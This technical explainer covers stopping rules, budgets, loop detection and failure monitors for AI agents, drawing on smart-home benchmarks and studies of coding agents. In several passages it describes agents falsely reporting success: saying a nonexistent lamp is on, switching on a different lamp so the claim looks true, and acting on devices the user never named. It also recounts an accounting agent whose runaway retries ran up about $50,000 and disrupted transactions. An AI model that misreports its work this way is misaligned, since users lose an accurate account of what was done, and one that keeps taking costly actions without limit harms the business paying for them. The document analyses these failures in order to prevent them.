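The right limit depends on the job. Among the projects that Hou and colleagues inspected, one allowed two tool calls and another relied on a default of three iterations, whereas the agents in *BABA-Bench* could take 150 actions.

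A money limit is the most direct way to control spending, but the program has to check it before each call:

spent so far + highest possible cost of the next call ≤ budget

The program can work out the second term because it can measure the text it is about to send and cap the length of the reply. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a call that reads 127,500 tokens without caching and can write up to 2,000 costs at most $1.10. If the program checks its spending only after each call, it can overspend by the cost of that call, or by more if several calls run at once.

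Cloud spending is harder to cap because charges may appear long after the agent has acted. According to InfoQ (2026), budget-based controls work "at invoice time", while alerts on specific actions work when the agent acts. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own cloud account with a policy that blocks expensive machines. In one incident that cost five figures, the credential involved had no spending restriction and could create any cloud resource; a narrower one would have blocked the request.

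### Raising an error or forcing an answer

When a run reaches its limit, the program can raise an error or ask the model for a final answer:

```
repeat at most max_turns times:
    (the loop as before)
then either:
    raise an error
or:
    return model(history + "Give your final answer now")
```

OpenAI's Agents SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error, and LangGraph has an equivalent, `GraphRecursionError`. An error does not present a failed run as a success, but the user learns only that the agent ran out of turns, which could mean that the garage has no lamp or that the agent needed two more steps. Unless the developer writes code to handle the error and save the history, the user may also lose the device list that would have shown whether the garage has a lamp.

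Forcing an answer can rescue a run that was nearly finished, and ReAct's fallback vote improved accuracy on HotpotQA. But if the question were when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, the same vote could return whichever year the model guessed most often, even though she won only two.

When a program forces a model to answer an invalid instruction at the limit, the model has already used all its allowed turns or spending without reporting the problem. A home assistant that can't turn on the garage lamp might still reply "The garage lamp is on". If the program leaves the tools available for that last call, the assistant might also switch on a different lamp to make the answer seem true.

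The wording of the final request probably matters. Xie and colleagues found that telling models they could decline raised correct refusals by ten points, although they did not test agents that had reached a limit. A safer final request would let the model answer or explain what is missing. The program can also add a fixed note that the run reached its limit, which is true in both cases.

### Finding loops that no limit covers

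A limit helps only if it covers the part of the program that repeats. Suppose an agent may take ten turns before a second model reviews its work and can send it back for another ten. If the reviewer can send it back any number of times, the total number of turns is unlimited. Limiting the whole process to five runs would cap the agent at 50 turns.

Hou and colleagues built an analyser, IAL-Scan, that looks for uncovered loops in source code without running the agent. The name refers to "infinite agentic loops". It works in five stages:

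1. It reads the project's Python files and records loops, retries, model and tool calls, additions to the history, exits and limits.
2. It adds connections that the framework creates behind the scenes. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can connect two steps in a cycle without writing a loop.
3. It combines these into a graph and finds every cycle, meaning a set of steps from which the program can return to where it started.
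4. It discards cycles that an effective limit covers. A limit that the framework applies by default counts, but an exit that depends on the model's output does not.
5. It gives a language model the relevant code for each remaining cycle, and the model filters out likely false alarms.

The analyser reports a cycle only if an agent can reach it and it either repeats something costly or keeps enlarging the stored history. Two of the researchers then checked every report by hand.

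Their main example comes from the open-source project bisheng, where the loop sits inside the code that calls models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    reply = model(messages)
    finish_reason = the reason given in reply
    for each tool call in reply:
        if the call is a web search:
            add reply and a tool message to messages
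        else:
            break
return reply
```

Each time the model requests a web search, the program adds to the history and calls the model again. The loop stops only when the model returns a reply with a different finish reason, and it has no limit on searches, turns or time. A developer who uses this code inside a larger agent may never see the loop, because from outside it looks like a single model call. A turn limit on the outer agent would count all the searches as part of one turn.

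Another problem is that `break` ends the inner `for` loop but not the outer `while` loop, so if the model requests any other tool first, the program calls the model again with the same history. A model that always chooses the most likely next token would probably make the same request each time.

### How common are uncovered loops?

Hou and colleagues ran the analyser on 6,549 projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. It found 340 possible problems in 264 projects, and the filtering model reduced the 340 to 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. In the other six cases, a limit did cover the loop, but in a form the analyser had not recognised.

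Of the 68 confirmed loops, 17 were retries without a cap, 16 were unlimited tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. The researchers judged that 65 could run up costs and 19 could fill the context window.

One of the loops was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned neither a tool call nor usable text, the program added the message "Respond with a real output" and tried again, with no limit on retries. A cap on tool calls would not have stopped this loop, because it repeated only when the model called no tool.

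The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of those examined, so detected loops with no effective limit were rare. The true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues looked for missed cases with two other AI-based methods and confirmed seven loops that IAL-Scan had not reported. They checked only the 264 projects where the analyser had already found a possible problem, so the check provides little evidence about the other 6,285.

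The filtering model's output also varied. It kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs on the same 340 candidates.

All the projects used at least one of eight agent frameworks, some of which set a limit by default. A home-made version of the nine-line loop has no limit unless its developer adds one, so loops that no limit covers may be more common outside this sample. However, the analyser identifies loops that could continue indefinitely, and Hou and colleagues do not report how often any did.

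More importantly for invalid instructions, the study leaves out loops that have a limit but make no progress, because the analyser cannot recognise them from source code. An agent with a 25-turn limit could search 25 times for a missing lamp, and its code would still pass the analysis. The low rate therefore shows that most of these projects had no detectable loop that was not covered by a limit, but it does not show that their agents stopped when they should have.

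### The accounting agent and its $50,000 bill

A missing limit can be expensive even when nobody is attacking the system. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, covered *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. Churchill (2026) describes the incident behind the $50,000 bill in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* and cites Mandiant as the source.

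By this account, a global financial-services company used an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it read and change its billing databases. The agent encountered a corrupted null value, an entry that should have marked missing data, and the tool it called to format the record failed. It then kept trying to force a correction, making more than 15,000 calls to online services in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions.

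The ledger task as a whole may have been possible, but the agent apparently could not repair that record with the tool it had. In that respect it was like an agent looking for a missing lamp, but each of its attempts cost far more and could alter financial data.

The figures imply more than four calls a second, at an average of no more than about $3.33 each. An agent that waited for a language model's reply before each call would struggle to work that fast, so many of the calls probably ran in parallel or went to other services. A turn limit might not have counted some of them. A one-hour time limit would have made no difference. A ten-minute limit would still have allowed about 2,500 calls costing $8,300 if the agent worked at a steady rate.

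Churchill recommends a budget and a cap on the rate of calls, both checked before every paid action. At the average price per call, stopping after 200 calls would have limited the cost to about $670. The limit would not have repaired the record, and the agent could still have disrupted transactions during those 200 calls. Churchill therefore also recommends that such an agent only propose changes to a ledger, leaving a person or a second check to apply them.

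He also recommends that an agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it cannot resolve, but it is hard to know which errors those are. Agents in *SimuHome* often corrected an invalid tool call and went on to succeed, so a rule to stop at the first error would have ended many of those runs. A cap on attempts per record would allow some recovery while preventing thousands of retries.

Security specialists now treat missing limits as a risk in itself. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth in its 2026 list for language-model applications, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows*. Capstone attributes the ranking to the many applications that set no hard limit on the computing, tokens or paid calls that one request can use. Outsiders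 can also increase an agent's tool use through the material it reads.

Capstone also reports that Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, warns of what she calls "denial of wallet". The service keeps answering normally while its costs exceed the budget, so a company that watches only for breakdowns or traffic surges may not notice until the bill arrives.

### What a limit costs on impossible tasks

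When an agent keeps searching for something that does not exist, a limit ends the run only after the agent has used its whole allowance. In the earlier lamp example, an agent that never reports the problem reads 97,500 tokens with a limit of 10 turns and 1.29 million with a limit of 40.

With caching, a 20-turn search costs well under a dollar at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, so a 20-turn limit nearly solves the problem of financial cost for a single household. A company would pay about $620 for a thousand such searches, compared with $70 if its agents stopped on the second turn, and more if the tools have their own charges.

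Lowering the limit reduces the waste but cuts off more valid tasks. The number cut off depends on how much valid tasks vary in length. ReAct's seven-step limit on HotpotQA did little harm because hardly any correct runs needed all seven steps. Smart-home requests vary much more in the number of steps they need, because a single sentence can refer to one device or dozens.

### A valid request that exceeded its budget

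*SMH-Bench* (2026) contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. In one of its two settings, the agent runs in a ReAct loop and has to look up each device's state and controls before using it.

In one task, a user expecting guests asked an agent to make the reception room feel warm and welcoming using the lights, air conditioning and music. The agent found four lights, made six more calls to inspect individual devices, and then set the power, brightness and colour temperature of one light. It exceeded its limit of ten tool calls before it could adjust the other lights, the air conditioning or the music.

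*SMH-Bench* attributes this to inefficient tool use, since the agent had understood the request. The budget was also too small for the agent's approach, because applying the same three settings to all four lights would have required 12 calls, even without inspections.

A simpler example shows how the number of calls grows. The user asks the agent to turn on every kitchen light that is off and set it to 70% brightness. The agent makes one call to find the lights, one to inspect each light, and two to control each light. For L lights, that is:

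tool calls = 1 + L + 2L = 1 + 3L

The agent needed 13 calls to succeed because there were four lights. A limit of ten would have allowed for exactly three. Given the order in which this agent worked, it would have left the third light on at 16% brightness and the fourth off. *SMH-Bench* does not explain why this run could use 13 calls when the other run had a budget of ten.

For requests like this one, a program could set the limit after the first call, once it knows the number of devices. If the first call found no lights, the formula would give a limit of one call, and the agent would have to report the problem immediately. Few tasks are this predictable, though. An agent that repairs software or searches the web usually cannot calculate in advance how many steps it will need.

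The effect of a limit also depends on the model. In the interactive setting of *SMH-Bench*, too many tool calls accounted for 75 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 261 errors (28.7%) and none of the errors by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 12,900 tokens per task, while the other three averaged about 3,400 to 3,500. If a developer chose a limit by testing one of those three and then switched to DeepSeek-V3.2, the limit could cut off many valid tasks.

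### Failures that never reach the limit

Most of the failures Cheng and colleagues recorded on impossible tasks would have happened with or without a limit, because the agents nearly always ended the run themselves.

Forced grounding can take as few turns as completing a valid request. An agent that lists the devices in the garage, switches on the hall lamp instead and reports success takes three turns, the same number as the valid request for the bedroom lamp. Any turn limit low enough to prevent that mistake would also prevent the agent from completing the valid request.

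## How can an agent tell during a run that it should give up?

A hard limit gives an agent the same number of searches regardless of what they find. An agent can do better by using the results. Each failed search makes it less likely that what it is looking for exists, so at some point another search is no longer worth running.

### When another search is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a device exists, h the probability that a search finds it if it does, V the value of finding it, and c the cost of the search. The agent should search again only while:

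p × h × V > c

Suppose that 61% of requests name a real device and that a search finds a real device 70% of the time. If the searches are independent, the probability that the device exists after n empty results is:

pₙ = (0.61 × 0.3ⁿ) / (0.61 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.39)

| Empty results so far | Probability that the device exists | Chance that the next search finds it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 61% | 43% |
| 1 | 32% | 22% |
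| 2 | 12% | 9% |
| 3 | 4% | 3% |

If finding the device is worth 20 times the cost of a search, the agent should continue while the next search has more than a 5% chance of success, so it should make a third search but not a fourth. Even this correctly calculated rule wrongly gives up on 2.7% of requests for real devices (0.3³). The cost of a search also rises during a run, because the model rereads a longer history each time, which is a reason to stop a little sooner.

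The calculation depends heavily on the searches being independent. If the agent repeats the same query and nothing in the home has changed, it will get the same empty result, so the probability stays near 32% however often it tries. A reworded query adds some evidence, but "garage lamp" and "garage light" may both fail for the same reason, for example because the owner named the lamp "workbench". A complete device list has an h of 1, so a single list without a lamp reduces the probability to zero.

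Agents rarely have any of these numbers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of systems in which one model coordinates several agents, describes the same trade-off between the expected gain from another step and its cost. None of the systems it covers used a model trained directly to decide when to stop. They stopped after a fixed number of steps or when an outside check, such as a comparison with the known answer, showed that the task was complete. Programs that try to stop sooner mostly rely on simpler signs of trouble.

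### Checking for repeated calls

A program can detect a repeated call without any information about the task. *Focused ReAct* (Li, Xu and Chen, 2024) treated a repeat as the signal to finish. When the model proposed an action it had already taken, the program sent it a message that it had enough information and should give a final answer. The program also restated the original question at every step.

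The researchers tested three small models on 150 HotpotQA questions. Accuracy rose from 2.0% to 12.6% for Gemma 2 2B, from 22.0% to 26.0% for Phi-3.5-mini and from 14.0% to 23.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's gain, which they report as 530%, is a rise from 3 correct answers to 19. Its average running time fell by 34%, but the other two models' times fell by only 3% to 4%. The researchers did not test the two changes separately, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the stopping rule.

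Their method assumes that an agent has gathered enough information by the time it repeats itself. That can be true on HotpotQA, where every question has an answer. In their example, the agent searched twice for the community of Marktown, which was the correct answer. When the instruction is invalid, a repeat more likely means the agent has run out of ideas. Demanding an answer then carries the same risks as demanding one at a hard limit, so a repeat is a useful trigger only if the message also lets the agent report failure.

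OpenDev, the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, responds to repeated tool calls in two stages. The program keeps a short fingerprint of the tool name and inputs for each of the last 20 calls. If a fingerprint appears three times, the program skips the tools for that turn and warns the model to try something else. If the same call recurs, the program pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. The developer added this check after seeing agents read a nonexistent file over and over, a small-scale version of following an invalid instruction.

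The pause is stronger than the warning because a model can ignore text but cannot run a tool the program has blocked. Still, the check may not end the run, because if the user refuses the call, the program adds some guidance and the loop continues.

Small differences between such rules change what they catch. According to Chen and colleagues, the coding agent OpenHands counts an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Because the rule checks the result, it doesn't flag an agent that is waiting for a job whose status keeps changing. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a rule that reminds the model after five identical calls in a row. Neither rule would catch an agent that alternates between two useless searches, but OpenDev's rule would, because it counts matches anywhere in its window.

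*CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer's screen, also looks for near-repeats. It checks whether the agent keeps acting on the same small area of the screen, keeps scrolling or waiting, or repeats a cycle of two to four actions. Most of these rules trigger after three occurrences within a short window, and the program then asks the model to confirm that the next action would continue a loop. But typed text must still match exactly, so the text rule would miss an agent that types "garage lamp" and then "garage light".

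A warning works only if the model responds to it. *RADAgent* (2026), an agent for analysing genetic sequencing data, prompts the model to summarise its work when the model repeats a call. The prompt appeared 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop 12 times. The other two times, the run continued to the limit on calls. A simulated model that the researchers had programmed to ignore the prompt also reached the limit.

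Blocking a repeated call stops the tool from running again, but the model may waste its next turn in another way. In the CodeGym experiments by Chen and colleagues, a program that refused exact duplicate calls shortened the average run only from 15.0 steps to 14.7.

Their results also show why a program should not end a run the first time an agent repeats a call and gets the same result. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of the runs with such a repeat, compared with 68% of other runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. A repeat was therefore a much clearer sign of trouble for the stronger model, but that model still succeeded in just over half of the runs with a repeat, and stopping at the first one would have lost all of those successes.

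### Counting searches that bring nothing new

Reworded queries are a bigger problem than exact repeats when an agent is looking for something that does not exist. A program can detect them from the results instead of the calls, for example by counting the searches since the agent last found something new.

*LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) used counters of this kind when running 16 models on 100 web-search tasks. The program had a soft threshold of 8 and a hard threshold of 14 for searches that made no progress, thresholds of 50 and 75 for total searches, and a limit of 120 passes through the loop. Soft thresholds generally prompt a warning and hard ones force a change, so an agent could search many times without progress before the program intervened. These thresholds may suit a long research task, but they are far too high for an instruction involving a missing lamp.

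A counter also needs a definition of "new". If every search for a garage lamp returns the same freezer and door, the program can easily detect that nothing has changed. On the web, each reworded search may return pages that are new to the agent but irrelevant to the question. A program that counts any new page as progress would reset its counter each time.

An agent that stops searching may still be unable to report failure. The *LongSearchEval* program rejects a final answer until the agent has read or searched the text of at least one page. This prevents answers based only on page titles, but an agent that finds nothing worth opening would have to open a page anyway before it could report failure.

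Some programs stop after repeated tool failures. *MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about images by searching the web. Its loop runs at most six times and ends early after two failed tool calls in a row. It also ends if the model sets a `should_stop` flag and gives that decision a confidence above 0.7. In every case, the agent then writes a final answer from what it has gathered.

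Neither rule suits impossible tasks well. A search that runs correctly and finds nothing may not count as a failed call, while two network timeouts would end a search that could have succeeded. The `should_stop` flag still relies on the model to decide to stop, and the confidence threshold makes stopping harder, because an agent that is only 60% sure that the answer does not exist must keep going.

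The table shows how each kind of check handles an agent that keeps changing the wording of its query.

| What the program checks | Example | Can a reworded query avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | OpenDev: three in the last 20 | Yes |
| Identical calls with identical results | OpenHands: four in a row | Yes |
| Searches without progress | *LongSearchEval*: thresholds of 8 and 14 | Only if it returns something that counts as new |
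| Consecutive tool failures | Peng and colleagues: two | Yes, if an empty result counts as a success |
| A second model's opinion | *TokenEconomizer* (2026) | Sometimes |

### Asking a model whether the run is stuck

A language model can recognise that "garage lamp" and "garage light" are attempts at the same thing. *TokenEconomizer*, a cost-control system for coding agents, therefore uses a second model call as a judge. To save money, it calls the judge only after a simpler rule has flagged a possible loop. The judge receives a summary of the run that includes the last 24 actions, search patterns, error types and, when available, the length of the run compared with a typical one.

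The judge's instructions are to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. They count exploring a new hypothesis as progress, so a judge could mistake a reworded search for a new idea. The digest also omits the text of the task, so the judge can recognise a repetitive run but cannot compare the user's request with what the agent has found. It could not detect that the user had asked for a lamp and that the device list contained none.

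A judge can also approve a stop too soon. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) compared judges that review the agent's work with a policy that requires evidence before a run may end. Across 576 short runs, half of them starting from an incomplete state, the policy reduced premature stops but used an average of 0.9 more turns and 4,653 more tokens per run than one of the judging systems. For a missing device, suitable evidence would be a complete list of the devices in the room, which a judge could check far more reliably than the agent's statement that it had looked everywhere.

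### Exit instructions and outside checkers

In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of ending a run: letting the agent decide when to stop, and having something outside the agent decide. They tested four older open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in five text-based environments with a limit of 40 steps. The environments were ALFWorld (household tasks), ScienceWorld (science experiments), BabyAI (navigation on a grid), Jericho (text adventures) and PDDL (planning games).

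The exit instruction let the agent end the run by writing "EXIT" when the task was complete or further attempts seemed pointless. The checker was a separate call to the same model after every step. It took in the history and returned yes or no on whether to end the run. Its stricter prompt listed four reasons to stop: repeated actions, no meaningful progress, signs that the task was complete, and a task that was no longer achievable. In the combined method, the checker first identified a possible stopping point, and the agent then received the exit instruction so it could confirm the decision to stop.

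Lu and colleagues measured the benefit as a reduction in redundant steps:

redundant steps = total steps − step at which the agent last completed a new subgoal

If an agent completes its third subgoal at step 12 and runs until step 17 without completing the fourth, it has taken five redundant steps. A successful run has none. The harm is the loss of progress on each task compared with a run that had no way to exit early:

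lost progress = max(progress without early exit − progress with early exit, 0)

The table averages their results over all 20 combinations of model and environment, giving each combination equal weight.

| Method | Success rate | Redundant steps | Lost progress | Total steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary ReAct | 26.0% | 11.4 | – | 33.2 |
| Exit instruction | 20.0% | 8.1 | 12.4 points | 27.5 |
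| Checker | 19.5% | 4.7 | 13.9 points | 16.2 |
| Both | 23.3% | 9.2 | 10.1 points | 29.9 |

The checker halved the number of steps but lost a quarter of the successes. Success fell in 18 of the 20 combinations. Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor, which is true of some combinations but not of the average. The combined method kept more of the successes, largely because it seldom stopped a run early, but it saved only about three steps per task.

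Individual results varied greatly, as the best and worst cases show.

| Model and environment | Method | Success rate | Redundant steps | Lost progress | Total steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B, ALFWorld | Ordinary ReAct | 76.1% | 2.3 | – | 19.0 |
| | Exit instruction | 61.2% | 1.4 | 17.4 points | 13.8 |
| | Checker | 70.2% | 1.4 | 8.7 points | 13.4 |
| | Both | 80.6% | 1.5 | 5.8 points | 17.0 |
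| Llama 3.1 8B, BabyAI | Ordinary ReAct | 41.1% | 8.2 | – | 27.1 |
| | Exit instruction | 41.1% | 5.3 | 10.5 points | 25.6 |
| | Checker | 16.1% | 1.6 | 30.5 points | 6.6 |
| | Both | 46.4% | 6.5 | 6.6 points | 25.1 |

With both methods, the 70B model completed six more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks and took two fewer steps on average. A difference of six tasks could be due to chance, and Lu and colleagues suggest that changing the prompt may have made the agent's behaviour more varied. Some tasks still went worse, so the table shows lost progress even though overall success rose.

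On BabyAI, the 8B model's checker ended runs after an average of 6.6 steps and cut the number of completed tasks from 46 to 18. Judged only by redundant steps, this result was excellent. The checker was the same small model as the agent, so it was no better at interpreting the task and stopped runs too readily.

The best method also depended on the model. On ALFWorld, the exit instruction reduced Mistral 24B's success rate from 58.2% to 31.3%, while it was 57.5% with the checker. Lu and colleagues had already chosen a strict or lenient prompt for each model after initial experiments, so a developer who uses one prompt for every model might get worse results.

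The researchers also tried passing an abandoned task to a stronger agent. Mistral 24B worked until its checker stopped it, then Llama 70B took over with whatever remained of the 40 steps. This raised success by more than 10% over Mistral alone. Llama completed about 15 of the abandoned tasks, and the pair failed only two that Mistral would have completed alone. A false stop is much less harmful when another agent can correct it. However, Llama alone had a success rate of 76.1%, so handing off makes most sense when the stronger model is much more expensive.

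Every task in this study had a solution, so no early stop was a correct response to an impossible task, though some ended runs that would have failed anyway.

### Asking models to predict their own failure

Newer models are better at assessing their own runs, but they tend to notice failure late. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each one turn by turn. At every turn, the model was asked to estimate how much more of its budget it would need or declare the task impossible. "Impossible" meant that the run would not succeed within its budget, which includes runs that failed on possible tasks.

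In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings came in the final fifth of the run. Weaker models predicted success more often than stronger ones.

Stopping at the first "impossible" would still have saved 64% of the tokens in GPT-5.2 Instant's failed runs and 28% in Claude Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.2 wrongly declared a successful run impossible in 6.6% of checks, and Opus did so in 2.2%. These rates are per check, and one false alarm is enough to end a run. Lin and colleagues estimate that success rates would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They did not count the tokens used to ask the question every turn.

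The results were worst on Search-R1, the task most like looking for a missing device, in which agents answer questions by searching. Three of the five models did not correctly flag a single failing turn. The runs averaged only two to four turns for most models, so there was little time for a warning, and stopping early would have saved almost nothing.

The closest thing to a test of impossible goals was a simulated warehouse in which the agent could reach its target in only half of the cases. After the first turn, the two Claude models scored 33.3% at telling reachable targets from unreachable ones, which is the score for giving the same answer every time. Over all turns, they scored 63% to 65%. The evidence they gathered during the run helped, but they were still often wrong.

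Training improved these judgements. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Reinforcement learning without such examples failed, and the model either declared everything impossible or produced replies in an invalid format. A model trained on one task and tested on another earned only 17% to 36% as much reward as it had on the original task.

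### Training a separate monitor

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained small models to monitor coding agents from outside. They divided completed runs on more than 4,800 programming tasks into short excerpts, each containing up to three recent actions and their results. If a run eventually failed, every excerpt from it became an example of when to abort. During a new run, the monitor calculates the probability of "abort" after step 5 and every three steps after that. The program ends the run if the probability exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that it would stop about 5% of runs that would have succeeded.

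A monitor has to save more than it costs. Let g be the share of running costs it avoids, m its own cost as a share of running costs, and r the share of successful runs it stops. The cost per solved task changes by a factor of:

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

The monitor lowers the cost per solved task only if g > m + r, where g is the share of running costs it avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of running costs, and r is the share it stops of the runs that would have succeeded. When Claude Opus 5 monitored runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it avoided 16.0% of the running costs. But monitoring cost 44.9% as much as the runs, and Opus 5 stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded, so the cost per solved task rose by 34.7%.

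Liang and colleagues replayed completed runs to compare their monitor with larger models acting as judges. The table shows their main monitor, a group of five small models, and the judge that best predicted failure in each setting. SWE-bench Pro contains harder problems than SWE-bench Verified.

| Runs and benchmark | Monitor | Change in cost per solved task | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
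|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | Small models | −4.5% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | +116.8% | 8.2% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | Small models | +0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | +34.7% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | Small models | −24.2% | 27.8% | 43.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | +59.3% | 13.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | Small models | −30.6% | 8.4% | 19.8% |
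| | Claude Opus 5 | −26.5% | 4.7% | 31.1% |

The small monitor was cheaper than the judges but not very accurate. It scored a failing excerpt higher than a successful one of similar cost about 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It nearly always let runs on Verified continue, but with the same threshold on Pro, it stopped 40 of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs and only 30 of its failing ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs may be partly responsible, since each additional check could raise a false alarm.

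That result still counts as a 24.2% saving because cost per solved task treats all tasks as interchangeable, but they aren't to a user who needs a particular bug fixed. Even in the most cautious successful case, GPT-5.6 Luna on Verified, the monitor saved about $1.50 and lost three solutions, which is worthwhile only if a solved software problem is worth less than about 50 cents.

Other recent methods also save computing time by accepting some false stops. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict failure from a model's internal activations, starting with the first round of a run. Its best result was on the crafting game TextCraft, where it saved 60.2% of tokens with a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, and 45.0% with a target of 95%. The method needs access to the model's activations, so it would not work for a developer who uses a commercial model over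 the internet.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a method that uses a trained predictor to stop a coding agent that seems likely to fail, then restarts it with the edits made so far. When tuned to stop 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the method saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens. For one model, a rule based only on the length of the run saved 11.4%, more than half of the 20.4% saved with the predictor. Restarting gives a wrongly stopped run another chance, but if the task is impossible, the new run will fail too.

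### Predicting failure is not the same as detecting an impossible task

Most of these monitors were trained on tasks that had solutions. They predict that a run will fail, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the code or chosen a poor approach, and the agent may then need to try again or hand the task to a stronger model. If the garage has no lamp, the agent should tell the user instead. A "likely to fail" score does not distinguish a poor attempt at a solvable task from an impossible task.

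False stops also matter more when impossible requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 requests are impossible, and a detector stops half of those and 5% of the rest. It would correctly stop 50 runs and wrongly stop 45. If the agent told the user the task was impossible each time it stopped, it would be wrong almost half the time.

A program can reduce this risk by having a detector trigger a better test instead of ending the run. In the earlier example, there is still a 12% chance that the garage lamp exists after two empty searches. If the program then has the agent request the full list of devices in the garage, the agent will either find the lamp or have good grounds for saying that there isn't one. When no tool can settle the question, as in most web searches, the agent can still stop, but it should report that it didn't find what the user wanted and say where it looked.

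## Can an invalid instruction be caught before the loop starts?

If an agent's program already holds a complete list of the devices in a home, it can check whether there is a garage lamp before the agent starts searching for one. The program starts the loop only if the home has what the instruction needs. Jin and colleagues propose this kind of check as the remedy for the failures they attribute to SAGE. It can prevent a long, useless search, but it also adds work to every valid request.

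### The two-stage method

The method starts from a snapshot of the home, a text that lists every room, the devices in it, and their current states and functions. In the first stage, a language model reads the snapshot and the instruction. For each operation the user wants, it checks whether the room exists, the device is in that room, and the device supports the action. It returns a verdict and a reason for each operation, and the instruction counts as valid, invalid or mixed. The program rejects an invalid instruction without any further model calls.

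Otherwise, a second model call writes the commands, with the first call's reasons in its prompt. Ordinary code then tests each command against the snapshot. A command a consists of a room r, a device d, a function f and any settings p, and it passes only if:

r is in the home, d is in r, and d offers f

The code replaces a command that fails with an error marker and keeps the rest, so one impossible request does not block the others.

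In Jin and colleagues' example, a user wants the bedroom reading lamp on, the kitchen dehumidifier at 50% and the front door locked. The kitchen contains only an oven and a fridge, so the first stage labels the instruction mixed. The second call drafts three commands, which the code tests:

| Command | Room exists | Device is in the room | Device has the function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the bedroom lamp | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |
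| Set the kitchen dehumidifier to 50% | Yes | No | No | Error marker |
| Lock the entrance lock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |

The system turns on the lamp, locks the door and tells the user that it found no kitchen dehumidifier.

The code can verify that a device exists, but not that the user asked for it. When a user named the store room, SAGE issued a command to a dehumidifier in the study room. That command would pass all three tests if the study room had a dehumidifier. Only the models can catch this kind of forced grounding. The tests also don't check the settings p, so a command to set a lamp to 500% brightness would pass.

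### What the first stage adds

Jin and colleagues ran 1,000 HomeBench tasks with and without the first stage. The system rejected 83.29% of invalid single-device commands without it and 88.69% with it. Both percentages fit a sample of 389 such commands, almost exactly the number expected from HomeBench's proportions. If the sample was that size, the first stage raised correct rejections from 324 to 345.

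In a single pass with no checks, the same small model had rejected only 14.07% of invalid instructions. That score comes from a different sample, but the gap is so large that most of the improvement must have come from something other than the first stage. The likely source is the rule-based test, which correctly rejects any command to a nonexistent device.

The first stage also caught fewer invalid commands than the name "semantic firewall" suggests. It stopped 181 of the 1,000 tasks before the second call. Even if all 181 were invalid single-device commands, the other 164 of the 345 correct rejections came from the second stage.

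The 21 extra rejections may still be the most valuable ones. Adding the first stage cut the failures from 65 to 44. Many of those 65 were probably commands to real devices that the user had not mentioned, since the code blocks commands to devices that do not exist. This is an inference from how the code works, because Jin and colleagues do not say what the failures were.

The method also seems to help with vague requests. If a bedroom has two lamps and one is already on, the snapshot is enough to show that "Turn on the lamp" means the other. On SAGE's own 50 tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, the two-stage method completed 71.43% of the clear tasks without asking the user an unnecessary question, compared with 42.86% for SAGE. Both systems handled 75% of the ambiguous tasks correctly, but the percentages fit a split of 42 clear tasks and eight ambiguous ones, and eight is too few to tell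 much about how the systems compare.

### Does the check save tokens?

The first stage reduced the number of code-generation calls but nearly doubled the total number of tokens.

| | Without the first stage | With the first stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| First-stage calls | 0 | 1,000 |
| First-stage tokens | 0 | 3,262,848 |
| Code-generation calls | 1,000 | 819 |
| Code-generation tokens | 2,982,070 | 2,554,231 |
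| Total tokens | 2,982,070 | 5,817,079 |

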